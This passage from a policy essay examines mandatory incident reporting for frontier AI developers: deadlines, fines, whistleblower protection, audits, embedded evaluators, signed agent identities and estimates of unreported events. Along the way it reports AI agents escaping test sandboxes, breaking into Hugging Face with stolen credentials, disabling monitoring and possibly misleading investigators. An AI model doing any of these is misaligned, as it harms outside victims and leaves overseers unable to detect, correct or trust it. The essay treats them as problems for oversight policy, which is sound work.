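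Extending the duty to everyone who runs an agent would greatly increase the burden on small firms. A bakery that uses an agent to order flour, for example, would need to know the reporting rules. A more practical law might require reports from companies that host agents or sell them to others, and let everyone else report voluntarily. Criminals running open-weight models at home still wouldn't report, which is a good reason to add other channels, but it doesn't weaken the case for requiring OpenAI to report a theft of its own weights.

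Pesticide incident reporting is a model for those channels. Wei and Heim describe a network in which farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies pass on information about harm. They cite a European Commission poll in which 81 percent of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and 10 percent told a government agency. An AI regulator would therefore miss most users' complaints unless deployers passed them on.

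### Deadlines and contents

The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, because they lead to unreliable reports or place an unrealistic burden on the people dealing with the incident. Limiting the first notice to what the company already knows would address most of this objection, and both SAFE and Moran's bill let companies add details later.

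SAFE's schedule is the most detailed. Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and report to the exchange within four business days. Customers would hear of a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Where appropriate, a member would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, and it would give an update on repairs within 90 days.

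Arnold and Llerena would allow even more time in many cases, including events like the Hugging Face breach, so that companies can focus on containing the problem. They favour periodic reports on models that aren't yet public, partly because these don't encourage developers to rush an assessment before a release. But a slow report can leave other developers exposed to the same fault. A short early notice that the regulator can turn into a warning for them seems worth the small distraction from containment.

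The fuller report needs to explain more than the date and type of event. For an escape from a test environment, Arnold and Llerena would want to know:

- how difficult the environment was to escape;
- what prompts and incentives the model had;
- which safeguards were missing;
- how long detection and containment took;
- whether there had been similar incidents before;
- when and how the company planned to resume testing.

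According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would require incident reports to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. It would leave any other requirements to future regulations.

### Who reads the reports

A report is useless if nobody qualified reads it. The same commentary notes that the FRONTIER Act appropriates no money for the Under Secretary's work and that the official would have neither a fixed term nor Senate confirmation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts an unprepared and underpowered office. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that requiring companies to report incidents does not give the government the ability to respond. Kolt and colleagues list government resourcing as one of the conditions for a working system.

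A reporting duty with a narrow trigger could require fairly few staff. California's attorney general has counted 80 known incidents at OpenAI. If ten developers each reported 80 incidents a year, and each report took an analyst two days, handling them would take about seven full-time analysts. If the law covered every blocked attempt in the earlier example, one developer alone would file 12,000 reports a year, and handling those would take more than 100 analysts. It may be harder to find people with the right expertise than to fund their salaries.

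Who receives the reports also affects how candid they are. Wei and Heim found that mandatory reports usually go to regulators, which makes it harder to combine learning with accountability. GovAI wants to achieve both by protecting candid reporters and checking that they make repairs. The FRONTIER Act would give one official the power to make rules, license auditors and receive incident reports, which may discourage candour.

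Confidential reports can leak, and a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the escape. The first notice could therefore omit the technical method, which the developer could show to investigators only if they needed it. But keeping everything secret would lose much of the benefit of reporting. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies, and they note that outside experts raised many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach because the discussion was public.

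### Protecting those who report

Developers also fear that a report will be used as evidence in a lawsuit. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from discovery in court. Wei and Heim warn that companies afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. Kolt and colleagues propose protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system, and GovAI would first test such protections in a pilot.

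An overly broad safe harbour could let a careless company escape responsibility by filing a report. The law can avoid this by protecting the report but not the conduct it describes. A victim could still sue over a break-in using other evidence, as the US cyber incident law allows.

A safe harbour is most effective if only companies that report promptly receive it. In the earlier example, disclosure cost the developer a net $45 million and getting caught cost $100 million, so the developer disclosed only if the chance of discovery was above 45 percent. Suppose a safe harbour cuts the cost of disclosure by $30 million but leaves the cost of getting caught unchanged. Disclosure then costs a net $15 million, and the threshold falls to 15 percent.

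Kolt and colleagues also suggest something like a bond for developers that join a voluntary framework. Each would pay a deposit up front and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. Staying silent would then cost a developer money even without a lawsuit, but a company that expected to have something to hide might not join.

### Logs, investigations and lessons

Investigators need evidence that developers might otherwise routinely delete. According to Axios, SAFE members would keep prompts, agent traces, tool calls, permissions and credentials from an incident. These records help investigators distinguish the three kinds of cause described in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which are the system itself (such as dangerous training data), its context (such as hidden instructions on a web page) and its reasoning (such as misunderstanding a request). Matias and Zhang warn that training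 can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, so records of what an agent did are safer evidence than the agent's own explanation.

Keeping everyone's conversations for years would seriously intrude on privacy. A law could instead require developers to preserve the relevant logs once they discover an event, but that would not recover logs they had already deleted. It could also set a longer minimum retention period for logs from training and internal tests, which usually raise fewer privacy concerns. Identifying the model responsible matters too, because Hugging Face could not tell from its own logs which model had attacked it.

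GovAI and CSET both want independent investigations, and CSET's Dixon and Frase also propose a dedicated agency. GovAI notes that EU law does not require an outside investigation. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no power to demand documents. OpenAI let outside researchers study the Hugging Face breach, but it set the limits of what they examined.

The US has already tried investigating cyberattacks this way without passing a law. The government created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, and *Congress moves at tech pace* praises its 2024 study of a break-in at Microsoft. But the board had no power to compel evidence, and the government dissolved it in January 2025, partway through an investigation into a major telecommunications breach. An AI investigation board created by executive order could be dissolved the same way.

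An investigation also takes time and money, so it makes sense only for the most serious events or those other developers are likely to learn from. GovAI would then require repairs and share the lessons across the industry. SAFE suggests forms these lessons could take, such as reusable tests and rules for detecting similar behaviour, which other developers could apply without knowing whose incident prompted them.

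### Would voluntary sharing be enough?

The strongest argument against a new duty is that companies are already building ways to share information. The Frontier Model Forum says its members' agreement led to concrete safety and security improvements in its first year, though it gives no figures or examples. It also warns that companies will share less if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report. According to Hoefer, three US agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026 for handling incidents during AI training.

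Governments could also collect voluntary reports themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) argues that such reports would give officials better data and let them write standards only where the evidence supports doing so. A voluntary system would burden companies less than a mandate, but developers would be less likely to take part the more they had to hide.

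Existing liability gives developers a reason to prevent harm, and California's lawsuit shows that a state can act without a reporting law. But a hospital can't sue over stolen model weights if it doesn't know about the theft. Lawsuits also usually come after the harm, when a warning can no longer prevent it.

The evidence that mandates work better is encouraging but limited. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1 percent. This result is stronger than those for breach laws in general, which are weak, but it comes from a different industry. Wei and Heim did not do a full cost-benefit analysis for AI, and they accept that other policies might achieve the same goals better.

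Congress may not decide on the FRONTIER Act soon. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. The bill would replace the incident-reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois, so any weakness in the federal version would apply nationwide.

### One escape under two rules

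Suppose an agent is taking a hacking test and finds a gap in the test environment's firewall. It reaches the internet, tries to log in to a university server and fails. Nobody loses any data or money, and the agent does nothing to hide its actions.

The harm-based rule in this example requires a report within 15 days of discovering that an AI incident has injured someone. The hazard-based rule requires one within 72 hours of any employee learning that an agent has left its test environment without permission. It also requires a fuller report within 30 days and an update on repairs within 90. Both rules send reports to a national AI safety office.

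| Day | What happens | Harm-based rule | Hazard-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent gets out | Nothing due | Nothing due, because nobody knows |
| 2 | An engineer reads an alert | Nothing due | The 72 hours begin; the developer must keep the logs |
| 5 | The developer confirms the escape | Nothing due | Short, confidential notice to the safety office; the university also hears |
| 30 | The logs reach their normal deletion date | The developer may delete them | The developer keeps them |
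| 32 | The developer finds the faulty firewall setting | Nothing due | Fuller report to the safety office |
| 92 | The developer finishes its repairs | Nothing due | Update to the safety office, which warns other developers about the setting |

Under the harm-based rule, the safety office never learns of the escape. The developer may still fix the firewall, but another company using the same setting gets no warning. Under the hazard-based rule, the office issues a warning, but not until day 92. It could have warned other developers as soon as it received the fuller report on day 32, or earlier if the first notice identified the likely cause.

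The reports are worth the trouble if they prevent something worse often enough. If each case costs the developer and the safety office $20,000 together, and a prevented break-in saves $5 million, the rule pays for itself if at least one case in 250 prevents a break-in. Nobody knows the real rate, but when Anthropic searched its test records after OpenAI's disclosure in July, it found three past break-ins.

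## How a regulator could discover that a developer had not reported

Suppose the engineer in that example reads the alert about the escaped agent, closes the ticket and tells nobody outside the company. Three days later, the developer has broken the hazard-based rule. The safety office receives no report, but it would also have received none if the agent had never escaped. The reporting duty is therefore subject to the same asymmetry it is supposed to correct, because the developer holds the evidence both of the escape and that it broke the law by not reporting it.

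### What a fine can do

In the earlier disclosure model, the developer's decision depended partly on *d*, the chance that a concealed event comes out anyway. A legal duty adds a fine, *F*, for staying silent, so the developer now reports when

*C* − *B* < *d* × (*C* + *K* + *F*)

The table uses the same invented costs as before (*C* = 50, *B* = 5 and *K* = 50, in millions of dollars) and an exchange rate of one euro to one dollar.

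| Maximum fine | *F* | *d* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | 0 | 45% |
| California, one violation | 1 | 44.6% |
| EU, turnover of 500 million or less | 15 | 39.1% |
| EU, turnover of 20 billion | 600 | 6.4% |
| EU, turnover of 50 billion | 1,500 | 2.8% |

California's fine makes almost no difference, while the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover makes a very large difference. But if a theft of model weights had only a 5 percent chance of becoming known, even a $600 million fine wouldn't be enough, because it would have to exceed $800 million.

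The calculation also assumes that the regulator always wins the maximum fine once the event is public. If the regulator has only a 10 percent chance of proving that the law required a report, a $600 million fine lowers the threshold to about 28 percent, not 6.4 percent. Proof is harder when the duty to report depends on harm, and sometimes the law doesn't require a report at all. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials thought this was the case for the Hugging Face breach. If they were right, OpenAI could have stayed silent without risking any fine under SB 53. A victim also can't sue a developer for failing to report, because only the attorney general can enforce that part of the law, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance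 Frameworks* (2026).

A fine for not reporting doesn't cover events that the developer never noticed, and it can give the developer more reason not to look. OpenAI has proposed a partial remedy. It wants California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Developers would have to watch for model behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. A developer could then no longer defend itself by saying that it hadn't looked, but somebody would have to check that the monitoring was taking place.

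### Employees

If fines stay small, regulators have to raise *d* instead. They should start with employees, who may know about both the event and the decision not to report it.

SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who takes information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to deal with the problem, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, but the law covers only staff whose job is to deal with the risk of such incidents. The on-call staff who handled OpenAI's alert of 27 June might qualify, but an engineer who came across the agents' message board while working on something else might not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to the bill for narrowing eligibility.

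The list of protected recipients leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. This matters because of a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026, described in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Whoever is right, an employee who has read about the dismissals may hesitate to tell an evaluator about an unreported escape.

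Even an employee who is willing to report the company has to know that an incident happened and that the company didn't report it. Someone who sees one odd alert may assume that another team has told the authorities, and because the reports are confidential, there is no public list to check.

### Audits of logs and tickets

Staff usually open a ticket when an alarm goes off and record how they dealt with it. An auditor can compare these tickets, and the logs behind them, with the reports the developer has filed, and so find unreported incidents even if nobody comes forward. The FDA's inspection of Zoll found unreported defibrillator faults in roughly this way.

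Suppose a developer has 10,000 tickets from the past year, and 20 of them describe events that it should have reported but didn't. An auditor who reads 200 tickets at random has about a 33 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. Reading 1,000 raises the chance to about 88 percent. Searching for words such as "sandbox" or "credentials" would probably be quicker, until staff learned to avoid those words.

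An audit can find only what people or systems recorded. Staff can settle a sensitive matter by phone, and routine deletion may remove the logs before the auditor arrives. The logs could also be wrong. An agent that disabled monitoring, as some of OpenAI's internal agents were able to do, might leave no record of what it did next.

The company being audited may also resist. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI has responded only with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).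 If so, the response is of little use for finding unreported incidents, because external communications contain only what the company has already told someone outside it. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to, and no court has yet tested either account.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see test records that outsiders normally don't see, and could ask staff about them.

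Anthropic has so far gone further. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that by 15 October, six people from METR had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can object publicly to a redaction. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

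METR can't see customer data, so it would probably miss a case like the 2025 espionage campaign, where the evidence was in a customer's conversations. It also can't see legally privileged information. A company deciding whether it has to report an incident will very likely ask its lawyers, and their advice is among the best evidence that the company knew about the duty and ignored it.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on the agreements, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will check whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use.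 Such attempts are close to what SB 53's deception clause covers, so Apollo could well come across a reportable incident.

Apollo might not be able to publish what it learns, though. It can't use information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo over lunch about an unreported escape, Apollo would have to find the logs. If it couldn't, and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could disclose only the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

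Companies have understandable reasons for such terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes their concern that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators publish, though Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Much of the conflict would disappear if evaluators could report suspected breaches of a reporting law to the regulator in confidence, but none of the published terms seems to give them that role.

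The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic named Accenture as its first evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Six companies pledged in a White House accord in September to work with an external auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A developer with a lot to hide can give evaluators little or no access.

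### Victims and traceable agents

A regulator that receives a victim's report of an event, but no developer's report of it, has reason to investigate. Victims can use SB 53's reporting channel, as O'Melveny explains, but they can report only what they notice, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. A victim who does notice may not know which developer was involved, in which case the regulator can't tell which developer has not reported.

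GovAI's recommendation of more reliable agent attribution is aimed at this problem. One possible design would work as follows:

1. The developer registers a public key with the regulator. Anyone can use this key to check a digital signature made with the matching private key, which the developer keeps secret.
2. Each agent signs its requests to other systems with the private key and adds a code for the particular run.
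3. A victim finds the signature in its logs and sends it to the regulator.
4. The regulator identifies the developer and asks for the records of that run.

A signature is better than a plain label because nobody can forge it without the private key, so a criminal couldn't easily blame another company's agent. Hugging Face could have used one to identify its attacker within hours.

However, the agents that most need tracing are the least likely to carry a signature. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly with stolen credentials, and an agent that has escaped its test environment may connect through someone else's server without its signature. A thief running stolen weights would remove the signing code. Traceable identities would work best for agents that misbehave while using their normal tools, such as the ones that filled a German wiki with posts and identified themselves as OpenAI's.

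If employees, audits, evaluators, victims and agent signatures each had an independent 10 percent chance of exposing a concealed event, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 41 percent, far above the 6.4 percent needed with a $600 million fine but still short of the 44.6 percent needed with California's fine. But the checks aren't really independent, and all five could fail together if nobody reads the log of an escape and the victim never notices.

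### Estimating what is missing

A regulator that catches nobody can still estimate how many events it is missing, if it has two lists that different people compiled separately. Suppose a developer reports 40 events in a year. Victims, researchers and journalists find 15, and six events appear on both lists. The developer has therefore reported six of the outsiders' 15, or 40 percent. If it reported the same share of all events, the total would be

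40 × 15 / 6 = 100

Together, the two lists contain 49 different events out of an estimated total of about 100, so about 51 are on neither list. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many in the next catch are marked.

With so few matches, the estimate is rough. Four matches would give a total of 150, and eight would give 75. A more serious problem is that outsiders could never have found some of the events. Suppose the true figures are these:

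| | Reached outside systems | Stayed inside the company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that occurred | 75 | 125 | 200 |
| Developer reported | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Outsiders found | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| On both lists | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The formula still gives 100, which is half the true number. The estimate would have been right if the developer had also reported 40 percent of the internal events. But a developer has the least reason to report events that nobody else could discover, so the estimate will usually be too low.

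A developer can also distort the estimate by reporting an event only after outsiders have exposed it. If it files reports on the other nine events that outsiders found, it will have 49 reports and 15 matches, and the formula will give a total of 49, which would mean that no events went unreported. This is a realistic worry because AI companies disclosed some of the 2026 escapes only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The regulator should therefore count a match only if the developer reported first.

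In California, only officials could do this calculation. Outside researchers can't match incident reports against a list of known events because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The state will publish a yearly summary of those reports and a separate one of reports from covered employees, according to ZwillGen. It would be a warning sign if employees reported many more events than developers did, but outsiders couldn't tell from anonymised summaries whether the two groups were reporting the same events.

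### Enforcement so far

California doesn't appear to have penalised any developer for failing to report an incident under SB 53. Its lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws, and the EU's investigation of the company is about whether a report was good enough, not whether one was missing.

The older laws may still give California a way to punish a developer for not reporting. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reported. If a company makes such a promise and then hides an incident, the state could argue that it misled the public, whatever SB 53 requires, but the state would first have to discover the incident. The current suit already accuses OpenAI of misleading people about how safely it tests its models.

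An authority with legal powers does seem to get information by asking for it. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the office still doesn't know the full extent of the problem and has asked the public for information. The office also had reason to suspect OpenAI before it asked, because Bonta opened his investigation after Hugging Face had detected the attack and published an account of it. If the agents had broken into a company that never noticed, and OpenAI had said nothing, his office would have had no reason to send the subpoena.
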